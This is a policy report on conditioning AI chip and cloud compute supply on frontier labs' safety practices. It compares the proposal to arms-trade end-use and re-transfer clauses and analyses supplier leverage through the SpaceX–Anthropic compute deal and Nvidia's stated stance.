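# Making the Supply of AI Chips and Cloud Computing Conditional on Frontier Labs' Safety Practices

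## What compute suppliers sell, and the arms-trade clauses the proposal copies

Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training those models and running them for customers takes compute (processing capacity), which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Most labs own only part of the compute they use. They buy chips, or rent access to them, from compute suppliers, few of which can serve customers this large.

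One AI governance proposal would use that dependence by having suppliers write into their contracts that they will deliver chips, or keep rented capacity running, only while the lab meets stated safety requirements. The proposal is modelled on the arms trade, where exporting states often make the buyer sign a commitment about how it will use the weapons and require it to ask permission before passing them on. Some also send inspectors to check that the weapons are still where they should be. How much of this a chip or cloud supplier could copy depends on what it sells and on how well the clauses work in the arms trade.

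### From chip designer to lab

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that labs use to train and run their models. These chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), do many simple calculations at once. AMD sells a competing line. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium respectively, and rent them out mainly through their own clouds.

These designers do not make their own chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processor for nearly every leading AI chip and mounts it beside stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers and racks, adding networking, power supply and cooling. Nvidia's recent rack systems connect 72 GPUs in one cabinet so closely that they can work on a problem almost as a single machine.

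Data-centre operators buy the racks. The biggest buyers include the general cloud companies, above all Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, usually Nvidia's. The better known include CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe. Some labs, including Meta and xAI (part of SpaceX since early 2026), get much of their computing capacity from large data centres they run themselves. OpenAI has rented capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

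Several of these companies have more than one role in the supply chain. Google designs chips, rents them out, and competes with the labs that rent them. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. A supplier may hesitate to enforce a condition against a lab it has invested in, and when it enforces one against a competitor, the competitor will suspect its motives.

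A chip supplier often has no contract with the lab. Nvidia may sell to a server maker or a neocloud, which then sells or rents to the lab. A condition set by Nvidia reaches the lab only if every company in between passes it on. Suppliers usually arrange this with a flow-down clause, which requires the buyer to include the same condition in contracts with its own customers.

### Delivered chips and rented compute

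After a supplier delivers a chip, the buyer owns it, keeps it in a building the supplier does not control, and can run it for years. If the buyer breaks a promise, the supplier can withhold the next order, end software updates and technical support, or go to court, but it ordinarily has no way to stop the chip from running. Withholding the next order can hurt a lab, because labs keep adding and replacing hardware. However, a lab that already has enough chips for a training run can still finish that run.

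A cloud supplier, by contrast, keeps the hardware in its own data centre and sells the lab access over a network. It has the technical means to withdraw that access quickly, but the contract may require notice or allow suspension only on listed grounds. A sudden cut would also disrupt service to the lab's own customers. SpaceX, as a cloud supplier, has publicly touched on reclaiming compute, and Nvidia, as a chip supplier, has touched on cutting off unsafe buyers.

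Some arrangements fall in between. A cloud company may build an entire site for one lab. It can cut off the lab's access, but would then have a very expensive building and no tenant. Or a lab may put its own chips in someone else's data centre, where the data centre's owner controls physical access and electricity but has no claim on the chips.

Once a chip supplier or an arms exporter has delivered its goods, it can rely only on the buyer's promise, any inspection rights it negotiated, and the buyer's hope of further deliveries. Arms exporters' contract terms developed in response to that weakness. A cloud supplier starts with far more control and has less need of a promise about where the goods will go, except when its customer rents the capacity to others.

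### End-use undertakings

An end-use undertaking is a buyer's signed promise about who will use the goods and for what. The American version is a form called the nontransfer and use certificate, or DSP-83.

A US company that wants to export classified items or "significant military equipment" (a legal category for the more dangerous items on the munitions list) must apply for a licence from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. Under *22 C.F.R. § 123.10*, the Directorate will not issue the licence until it has a completed form signed by the American applicant, the foreign consignee (which receives the shipment) and the foreign end-user (which may be a different party). If the end-user is not a government, the Directorate may also require the destination country's government to sign.

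The consignee and end-user promise not to re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the equipment without prior written approval from the State Department. The restriction covers disposal outside the named country "or to any other person" (Department of State, 2014), so the buyer also needs approval to transfer the equipment within that country. The completed form containing this promise goes to the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), where officials consider the eligibility of the parties and the proposed end use before deciding on the licence, according to a December 2025 DDTC statement.

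The newer wording of the rule exempts exports under two special arrangements, one for Canada and the other for Australia and the United Kingdom. The rules are stricter when an American company licenses a foreign firm to build the equipment. The Department of State's *Nontransfer and use assurances* (2012) prescribes clauses for the two companies' contract. One bars any transfer until the DSP-83 is signed. The other requires the foreign firm to get the US government's written approval before it commits to a sale outside the agreed territory. Where classified material is involved, the Department of State's *Nontransfer and use assurances* (2023) also requires a signature from a representative of the foreign government, or the same assurances in a diplomatic note. These clauses are the closest the arms trade comes to a private safety condition, since they sit in a commercial contract between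 two companies, although the US government wrote them.

Britain's end-user undertaking works in much the same way up to the point of the promise. According to the government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance*, the overseas end-user completes the form, or a "stockist" does if the goods will wait in a warehouse for a later customer. The UK exporter then submits it with its application for an individual licence. On the *End-user and Stockist undertaking form (EUU)*, the exporter describes each item and marks every party involved, with separate boxes for the consignee, an intermediate user and an "ultimate end user". AI chips pass through a similar chain of parties. In July 2025 the licensing office, the Export Control Joint Unit, merged the separate forms for end-users and stockists, allowed digital signatures and stopped requiring company letterhead (*NTE 2025/20*, 2025).

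British open licences cover repeated shipments. The *Open individual export licence (OIEL) undertaking template* must accompany each shipment and be available for inspection. The exporter keeps the undertaking and the state audits it afterwards, which would suit a compute supplier with a standing contract better than a new application for every delivery.

The British promise is also narrower than the American one. In the wording revised by *NTE 2022/29* (2022), the buyer undertakes not to re-export the goods to an embargoed destination where doing so would breach the embargo. This leaves the buyer free to resell to anyone else, whereas the American form forbids every onward transfer unless the State Department agrees. A promise about end use therefore does not have to include a veto over resale, which is a separate instrument with its own drawbacks.

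### Re-transfer consent

The second instrument, re-transfer consent, bars the buyer from passing the goods on without permission from the original supplier or the exporting state. Its main American source is section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons that the US government itself sells or leases to other governments. Before such a sale, the buying country must agree to get the President's consent before transferring title or possession to anyone except its own officials and agents, or using the weapons for purposes other than those for which the United States supplied them. It must also protect them about as securely as the United States would.

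Under the section, the President may consent to a transfer only if the United States would itself supply the item to the proposed recipient, so a buyer cannot help others get around the limits on direct sales. He must notify Congress before consenting to larger transfers, and must report unauthorised transfers to Congress after they happen.

Switzerland is the best-known recent case of a state using such a right against a friendly buyer. Before the latest reform, its War Materiel Act generally granted a licence only if the buying government declared that it would not re-export the materiel (*Federal Act of 13 December 1996 on War Material*, 1996, translation on droit-bilingue.ch). Under the implementing ordinance, also on droit-bilingue.ch, the buying country promises not to export, sell, lend, give away or otherwise transfer the goods abroad without the consent of the licensing authority,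 the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO). SECO requires the original declaration with the licence application, on the end-user's official letterhead, showing who signed it and in what capacity.

Germany had bought Swiss-made 35 mm ammunition for its Gepard anti-aircraft tank on these terms. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Germany decided to give Gepards to Ukraine and wanted to send the ammunition with them. Reuters' *Swiss veto German request to re-export tank ammunition to Ukraine* (2022) reported that the Swiss authorities blocked the transfer in April. In June the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, refused requests from both Germany and Denmark. Germany's defence minister, Christine Lambrecht, tried again in October over about 12,400 rounds, and Switzerland refused again because the law had not changed since June. The Federal Department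 of Economic Affairs, Education and Research's *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (2022) explains that neutrality law obliges Switzerland to treat both sides of a war equally, and that the War Materiel Act rules out supplying a country in an international armed conflict.

Germany already had the rounds, so Switzerland had no physical control over them. Germany still asked for permission, accepted the refusal, and asked again. This is good evidence that re-transfer clauses can bind even a much larger state that badly wants to break them, at least when the two governments expect to keep dealing with each other for decades. It is weaker evidence about two companies, because the buyer may have other suppliers.

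The restriction also left a gap. The June decision, announced in SECO's *Ukraine*, still allowed deliveries of individual parts and assembly packages to European defence companies, even if the companies would use them in weapons that might later go to Ukraine. Switzerland kept control of finished ammunition, but it stopped treating a component as Swiss once it was built into another company's product. AI chips are also components, so a chip supplier would leave the same gap if its condition applied only to complete systems or lapsed once a server maker had built the chips into a server.

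Switzerland's consistency hurt its arms industry, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe* indicates. In a separate Swissinfo report, the German ambassador said it was essential that Germany be free to dispose of the war materiel it buys, and that more and more Swiss arms companies were expanding production in Germany and other friendly countries. So the clause still restricted goods already sold, but some of the business moved to places where it would not apply.

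Parliament loosened the law on 19 December 2025. Non-re-export declarations had been required as a general rule. Under the new Article 18, in the Assemblée fédérale's *Loi fédérale sur le matériel de guerre* (2026), the Federal Council may require one for reasons of foreign policy, neutrality or security. The authorities will generally not ask for a declaration for parts that enter an international value chain. Opponents forced a referendum, and on 29 November 2026 voters approved the change with 54.3 percent in favour, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). The government will decide when it takes effect.

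Accounts of the reform differ on how much of the veto survives. Keaten (2026), in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*, wrote for the Associated Press that buyers would no longer have to sign off. But the Act keeps the declaration available case by case, and it has no clause releasing buyers from declarations they have already signed. Direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal. Before the vote, the foreign ministry (EDA) pointed out in its *Faktenblatt Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* that Switzerland's duties under neutrality law continue however parliament changes the Act.

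The reform's main beneficiaries are 36 partner states, most of them European or otherwise Western. The Swiss Federal Council's *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026) explains that a partner involved in an armed conflict may still receive Swiss materiel, provided that it does not use the materiel in that conflict and that the supply is consistent with neutrality law and Switzerland's other obligations. Switzerland has given up part of its veto over resale, and because it carries out no post-shipment checks in these states, it relies on partners at war to keep their promise about how they use the materiel.

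### How governments check the promises

The United States has the largest published record of checks. Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act requires the State Department to monitor end use, and the regulation in CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring* places all commercial exports of defence articles under a programme called Blue Lantern. Officials can check an export before they grant the licence, after the licence but before shipment, or after delivery. They try to confirm that the foreign parties exist and are what they claim to be, that the order is genuine, and that the recipient is keeping to the terms on use, transfer and security.

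*Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the State Department's latest report, which covers fiscal year 2025. Officials began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. They closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 percent of them unfavourable. The share was above one third in fiscal year 2024, according to the firm's earlier summary, *Defense export checks find continued problems*.

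The Directorate uses a watch list of about 295,000 entities to pick out applications for a possible check, so the sample leans towards suspicious cases and the 27 percent figure is not the share of exported weapons that go astray. In 2025 officials reviewed 173,514 matches between names on applications and names on the list, or roughly 445 for every check they began. Many checks also take place before anything has shipped, and an unfavourable result at that stage may mean that the system worked. The regional figures are weak evidence too. South and Central Asia had the worst rate, at 50 percent, but the region accounted for only 4 percent of new checks, or about sixteen cases.

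The reasons for the bad results are more useful to anyone drafting a condition. The most common was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, up from 32. Another 29 involved derogatory information about the foreign party or doubts about its reliability. In 20 cases officials could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods, in 9 they could not establish that the foreign party existed, and in 5 they found no secure storage. (These add up to 118, more than 27 percent of 350, so some cases must have had more than one cause.) Since most of the trouble was in getting an answer at all, a clause that requires the buyer to cooperate with checks, and treats refusal as a breach in itself, would cover more of these cases than a clause aimed only at proven misuse.

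After an unfavourable check, the buyer usually fails to get its next licence. Officials return or deny the application, remove a party from it, add names to the watch list, or refer the matter to the Directorate's compliance office. They can seldom retrieve goods they have already allowed to be exported, and a chip supplier would have the same problem with chips it had already delivered.

Follow-up is weaker still for weapons that the US government sells directly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these sales in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). As of February 2025, the Department of Defense was tracking more than 150 incidents that could be violations of the buyers' agreements. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO found that for most of the known incidents, the State Department could not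 show that it had ever determined whether they met the legal threshold for a report. It also had no readily available record of which partners had complied, which could inform later sales. The department lacked a settled procedure for deciding whether an incident was a breach, and a private supplier with no legal duty to decide could easily end up in the same position.

Germany checks far fewer cases, and its procedure is simpler. According to GKKE (2025), a body of the German churches that publishes its own yearly review of arms exports, the recipient must agree to on-site checks while the licence application is pending. After delivery, German officials may visit to check whether the weapons are still in the country and with the end-user named in the declaration. The government adopted these checks in 2015 and made the first visits in 2017, to South Korea and to India, where officials looked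 for precision rifles. By the end of 2023 it had carried out twelve checks, all on small arms and light weapons, and found no problems.

The checks have since become slightly more frequent. German officials visited seven countries in 2024, though the government has not disclosed which weapons they examined or whether every visit ended without complaint. The government told parliament that in 2025 officials checked state recipients in Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil (Bundesregierung, 2026). It considers itself a pioneer of the method in Europe, and a 2025 revision of the EU's common rules on arms exports mentions that member states may require end-users to accept such checks.

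Finding no violations in twelve visits over seven years doesn't justify much confidence that buyers comply. Buyers may behave because they expect a visit, or a dozen visits may have been too few to find anything. GKKE supports the visits but wants many more of them, because a small number does little to deter. It would also extend them to larger weapons and, where there is concrete evidence of illegal re-export, to NATO and EU members. GKKE also cites a newspaper headline that the threat of a check had scared off an Arab customer. That can be read as deterrence, but a company's sales department will probably see it as a lost sale.

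Germany does get the timing right, because it obtains consent to inspection before it grants the licence, while the buyer still wants something. A supplier that delivers first and asks for access later will have much less leverage.

### A private seller in the state's place

In all of these cases a government makes the demand, and the exporter's role is mostly to collect the buyer's signature, because it cannot get a licence without one. Under the compute proposal, the seller itself would decide to require a promise, choose its terms, and bear the cost of insisting on it.

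This removes much of what gives an arms undertaking its force. The State Department can refuse a licence to every American exporter at once, so the buyer cannot turn to another American arms company. A cloud supplier's refusal does not bind other suppliers. The state also has embassies, criminal penalties and a diplomatic relationship through which a broken promise harms the buyer beyond the deal at hand. A supplier has its contract, the courts, and the lab's need for more compute. When the Swiss found their government's terms too strict, they could vote to change them, but neither a lab nor the public can vote on a chip company's terms.

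A safety condition would also change what the buyer promises. Arms undertakings mostly concern where the goods are, who has them and for what purpose, while a safety condition would concern how the buyer does its own work, including what it tests its models for, how it guards them and what it does when a test goes badly. The arms trade has one close parallel, the promise in section 3 to keep the weapons secure. That promise also covers the buyer's conduct, but inspectors can check it by looking at a storeroom, and most of what a lab does for safety is harder to see. Governments already control exports of some AI chips, and know-your-customer rules, which require a supplier to establish who a customer is and what it does, come from the same tradition. These measures deal mainly with who gets compute and only slightly with how careful the recipient is.

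However, unlike an arms exporter, a cloud supplier can remotely cut off access to what it has sold.

In the rest of this report, a safety condition is a term in a contract for chips or rented compute that makes supply depend on the safety practices of the lab that will use them. To work, it must name a requirement, such as publishing and following a frontier safety framework (a policy setting out which model capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do when they appear) or admitting an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests the lab's models or inspects its practices). It must also specify how the supplier will find out whether the lab complies and what happens if it does not. A chip supplier can do little more than halt further deliveries, while a supplier of rented compute can also suspend service. The supplier may contract with the lab directly or reach it through a neocloud's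 flow-down clause. A ban on unlawful use, which is in any cloud company's standard terms, is not a safety condition because it does not address the lab's safety practices. A term that does address them counts whether the supplier adopted it by choice or because a government required it.

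## Measuring the supplier's leverage

A lab has a financial reason to accept a safety condition when refusing would probably cost it more than complying. Let C be the cost of complying, and L the lab's loss if the supplier withdraws its compute. Let p be the chance of withdrawal if the lab refuses, and q the chance of withdrawal even if it complies. The lab gains by complying when

(p − q) × L > C

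The probability q that a supplier would cut off a well-behaved lab is easy to overlook. A supplier that may want its compute back for its own business can do a lab great harm and still have little influence on its conduct, because good behaviour would not protect the lab.

### What determines the size of the threat

The loss L depends on the supplier's share of the lab's capacity and on how long the lab would have to manage without it. That period is the time the lab needs to replace the compute, minus the notice it gets. If replacement takes nine months and the contract requires three months' notice, the lab is without that capacity for six months.

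Building replacement capacity is slow. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its initial public offering, gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data centre. SpaceX brought the first cluster at its Colossus site online in 122 days, inside the shell of an existing factory, and the first at Colossus II in 91. A lab with 90 days' notice can't count on building a data centre in time, so it has to rent from a company with spare capacity.

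A lab can replace a supplier's capacity sooner if it can use several kinds of chip. Software tuned for Nvidia's GPUs needs rework before it runs well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic has already done much of that work. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent years on software that places each job on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or AMD GPUs. This weakens any single chip designer's hold on Anthropic, while a lab whose code runs only on Nvidia hardware is much more exposed. However, nearly all the alternatives rely on TSMC, so an order for a different chip may join the same queue.

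A lab that owns compute loses less if a cloud supplier withdraws. Google DeepMind, whose parent designs chips and runs its own data centres, would lose little. Anthropic is moving partway in that direction with Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. A dedicated site gives Anthropic more control than ordinary cloud service does, but Anthropic still doesn't own the compute.

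The chance that the supplier carries out the threat, p, depends on what withdrawal would cost the supplier. It would lose the lab's payments until it found another customer or used the capacity itself. If it owns shares in the lab, it would also lose part of their value. The lab can estimate these losses and will discount a threat that the supplier can't afford to carry out.

### The SpaceX and Anthropic agreement

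The best-documented case began in May 2026. Anthropic had what Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) called a severe compute deficit, and SpaceX had unused compute. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. Later that month the companies added capacity at Colossus II, for a total of about 325,000 GPUs. SpaceX disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month.

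Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, then described something close to a safety condition. In posts quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed, and that SpaceX would supply AI companies that take the right steps to make AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

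None of the published descriptions of the contract contains this term. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that the press release did not mention it, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. SpaceX's amended prospectus covers the price, the notice period and the ownership of Anthropic's data and models. It also says SpaceX can reallocate the capacity to its own projects if it needs to, but it does not mention harm. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter post that compares the two companies' filings, quotes the passage on these agreements from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and that passage does not mention harm either.

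The full contracts are not public, so the term could still be in them. On 29 May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, because they were ordinary contracts on which its business did not substantially depend.

The accounts of how long the deal lasts look contradictory:

- On 20 May, in SpaceX's first public prospectus, Anthropic was to pay through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported.
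- On 28 May Musk wrote that it was "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", in a post quoted by Gizmodo.
- On 1 June, in the amended prospectus, the price and end date were unchanged, but the 90-day right now began only after an initial three months.
- On 26 October, in its S-1, Anthropic described amended agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can cancel until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice.

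These accounts are mostly consistent. The original deal could run until May 2029 at the latest, but neither company had promised to stay that long. It had to last at least three months plus 90 days' notice, or about 180 days, which is probably what Musk meant. Read literally, his post adds the notice period to the 180 days, for a minimum of 270. The amended prospectus is better evidence than a post because a company is legally answerable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. The first prospectus left out the initial period. The October terms are different because the companies had renegotiated. Anthropic took far more compute, and the earliest date either side could give notice moved from about August 2026 to January 2027.

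The change also makes Musk's unconfirmed term more important. SpaceX hardly needed it under the June terms, because it could leave for any reason after the first three months. Without it, the October terms prevent SpaceX from ending the first agreement before April 2027 or the second before the end of May, whatever Anthropic's models do.

Musk's other remarks bear on q. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as writing that SpaceX had requested the short term and might need the compute back "if compute gets super tight". He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", which would in practice lengthen the notice and reduce the loss. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years and attributed most of the doubt to Musk's habit of changing his mind. If Munster was right, Anthropic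 had a substantial risk of losing the compute for reasons unrelated to safety, even if it complied with a safety demand.

### What a withdrawal would cost each side

Forlini reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or about $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and compute expense of $9.86 billion, which lowers the ratio to about $1.72. The table applies these ratios to the SpaceX compute. For SpaceX, it assumes that the capacity goes unused and that all other revenue stays at its first-quarter level (June column) or third-quarter level (October column).

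| | June terms | October terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Fees during 90 days' notice | $3.75 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Anthropic revenue that the compute supports, per month | $2.6 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Anthropic's monthly loss, after it stops paying the fee | $1.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| SpaceX's monthly loss while the capacity is empty | $1.25 billion | $3.1 billion |
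| Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue | 44 percent | 49 percent |

On the October terms, a three-month gap in supply would cost Anthropic about $6.7 billion, and three months with the capacity unused would cost SpaceX $9.3 billion. Both estimates are rough. Anthropic's is less certain because the company disclosed that its short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute on long contracts. If the SpaceX capacity costs 50 percent more per unit than Anthropic's average, it supports about $3.6 billion of revenue a month, and losing it would cost Anthropic less than $0.5 billion a month. At a premium of 72 percent, the fee Anthropic saved would equal the revenue it lost.

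Anthropic could also protect its sales by taking compute away from research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). So a withdrawal would probably delay the next model before it cut off many customers. The table doesn't include the loss from that delay, which might be bigger than any loss it does include. Customers who met tighter usage limits might also leave, and many of them can do so with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026).

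SpaceX's loss depends almost entirely on how fast it can find new customers for the capacity. The chips and buildings are already paid for, so nearly all the lost rent would be lost profit. SpaceX told the SEC that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute is so scarce. It had a reason to argue this, since admitting dependence on Anthropic would have obliged it to file the contracts. Its later accounts cast some doubt on the argument, because one unnamed customer provided 34.5 percent of third-quarter revenue, about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic.

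Deals with other customers, however, provide independent evidence of demand. *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) puts the capacity at about 110,000 GPUs, so Google would pay roughly $8,400 per GPU each month, whereas Anthropic paid about $3,800 under the June terms. The chips may not be comparable, but a supplier that can get anything close to Google's price from the next customer loses little by dropping the current one. *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (Axios, 2026) reports a further deal with Reflection AI, a developer of open models, again with 90 days' notice after three months.

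Taking the compute back for its own use is less attractive to SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that when SpaceX tried to use the site for its own model, Grok, it had problems with mismatched chips and with delays in the links between Colossus 1 and its other data centres.

### One supplier among many

Anthropic buys from so many companies that SpaceX's share of the total is small. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, of which at least $389.9 billion goes to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. An earlier draft of the S-1, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, listed $111 billion for Google Cloud, $110 billion for Amazon Web Services, $31 billion for Microsoft, up to $86 billion for the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, and more than $160 billion for TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. Published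 totals range from Forlini's $542 billion to the $895.4 billion in Anthropic's November amendment, partly because they count different things; the November figure covers commitments of every kind.

SpaceX's $120.5 billion is about 13 percent of that largest total and 25 percent of the cloud purchases. On those numbers, SpaceX's withdrawal would be unpleasant but bearable.

SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute spending looks very different over the next year, because most of the money due to other suppliers is due later. In the third quarter of 2026, short-term compute accounted for $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.86 billion compute expense, or just over half. Anthropic has not named the seller, but the amount nearly matches what SpaceX received from its largest customer. A full year at $3.1 billion a month would come to $37 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's longer-term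 suppliers are due about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. SpaceX's share of capacity is smaller than its share of spending, because its compute is more expensive. If it cost twice as much per unit as the rest, SpaceX would have supplied about a third of the capacity in the third quarter.

Some of the replacement capacity may also arrive late or never. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or carry termination rights, and Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. AMD is due to provide a first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, subject to conditions on price and financing. About 401 megawatts more, from the data-centre company TeraWulf, should follow from late 2027. SpaceX's leverage is therefore likely to peak between April 2027, when it can first leave, and the arrival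 of that capacity. A supplier's share of the lab's usable capacity in the months when it could withdraw is a better measure of its leverage than the headline value of its contract.

Suppliers that own shares in Anthropic could lose enough on them to undermine a threat to withdraw. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12 percent. Parekh puts Anthropic's value at around $2 trillion. If a withdrawal reduced that by a tenth, an investor with 12 percent would lose $24 billion on paper, more than a fifth of what the draft S-1 had Anthropic paying Amazon Web Services over its whole contract. Forlini lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors in Anthropic but not SpaceX, so SpaceX apparently would face no such loss.

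A supplier that also funds a lab can withhold money without cutting off the lab's compute. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic opens in stages as Amazon delivers compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Broadcom may finance up to $42 billion of leased chips. So suppliers already attach performance conditions to their funding, although the known ones concern sales and deliveries. The same kind of agreement could include a safety milestone, and missing it would cost the lab money without interrupting service to its customers. Withholding money gives suppliers less leverage over Anthropic than over a poorer lab, because Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

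### If another seller steps in

A lab's ability to switch suppliers rather than accept a safety condition depends mostly on how scarce compute is. The usual objection to such a condition is that the lab will switch, so the supplier loses a customer and nothing else changes.

Suppose first that compute is scarce, as it was through most of 2026. Other suppliers have sold most of their capacity, so Anthropic would have to outbid their customers or wait for new buildings. If it needed nine months to replace the SpaceX capacity and had 90 days' notice, the six-month gap would cost it about $13 billion on the October terms. SpaceX could use the notice period to find a new tenant and might lose nothing. The threat is therefore credible and would hurt Anthropic, so the objection mostly fails.

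If compute is plentiful, SpaceX has more to lose than Anthropic from ending the contract. Anthropic can find new capacity within the notice period, probably at a lower price, and may even be glad to leave an expensive contract. SpaceX would lose $18.6 billion if its data centre stood empty for six months. Threatening to end the contract would therefore give SpaceX no leverage. A supplier that wants safety terms should negotiate them while compute is scarce, in a contract that will outlast the shortage.

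It's hard to tell how long the shortage will last. The conditional commitments amount to a great deal of capacity if all of it gets built. But Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that rely on AI data centres for their revenue, and he expected many neoclouds to fail or merge. He runs one of their competitors, so he isn't a neutral source. If he is right, labs will have fewer sellers to buy from.

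Even when compute is scarce, one supplier's refusal does less for safety than the harm to the lab suggests. SpaceX would rent the chips to Google, Reflection or another developer, or use them for Grok, so the total compute available for AI would stay the same. The refusal makes the world safer only if the next user is more careful than the lab it refused, or if delaying that lab is valuable in itself.

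A supplier's refusal to sell puts much more pressure on a lab if other suppliers also refuse. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for about 82 percent of Anthropic's cloud commitments, and Anthropic would struggle to replace all four at once. An agreement between them to refuse would raise competition law issues. Each could adopt a similar condition independently, but the first to do so risks losing customers to the others.

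A single supplier can realistically obtain only a condition that is cheap for the lab. If refusing raises the chance of withdrawal by ten percentage points, and withdrawal means the $6.7 billion loss from a three-month gap, Anthropic should accept any condition that costs it less than about $670 million. That would easily cover an independent evaluator's fees. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators anyway, so the condition would mainly stop it from changing its mind. The same demand could change what a more reluctant lab does.

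Slowing development is far more expensive. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third. A pause that cost it one such increase would leave it at least $5.4 billion poorer, because it owes much of its compute bill whether or not it uses the capacity. Pausing would be worthwhile only if refusing to pause raised the chance of withdrawal by about 80 percentage points with a three-month gap, or 40 with a six-month gap. Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as meaning that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. SpaceX alone probably couldn't change that, even in the spring of 2027.

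## Deciding whether a supplier may set safety terms

A supplier with enough leverage to impose safety terms on a lab must still decide whether the lab's safety is its concern. Asked in an October 2026 interview whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "It's a hypothetical, but yes", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). But he said in the same interview that Nvidia would talk to the company first. "We don't run other people's companies," he said, adding that there is a limit to how far Nvidia judges what others do with its general-purpose technology.

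Huang gave no test for what counts as unsafe. He thinks the current level of concern is unwarranted, so his threshold is presumably high. For now Nvidia is supporting safety without conditions by donating $250 million worth of computing time over five years to British researchers.

Huang had sounded tougher in September. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reports that he wanted labs closed if their experiments were unsafe and cited civil and criminal liability for rogue agents (AI systems acting outside their developers' control). He said he did not oppose regulation but called the present alarm about frontier labs a distraction. Since he was talking about liability, "we" probably meant society acting through the law rather than Nvidia withholding chips. The two statements are consistent if Huang thinks the law should deal with dangerous labs and a supplier should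 step in only as a last resort.

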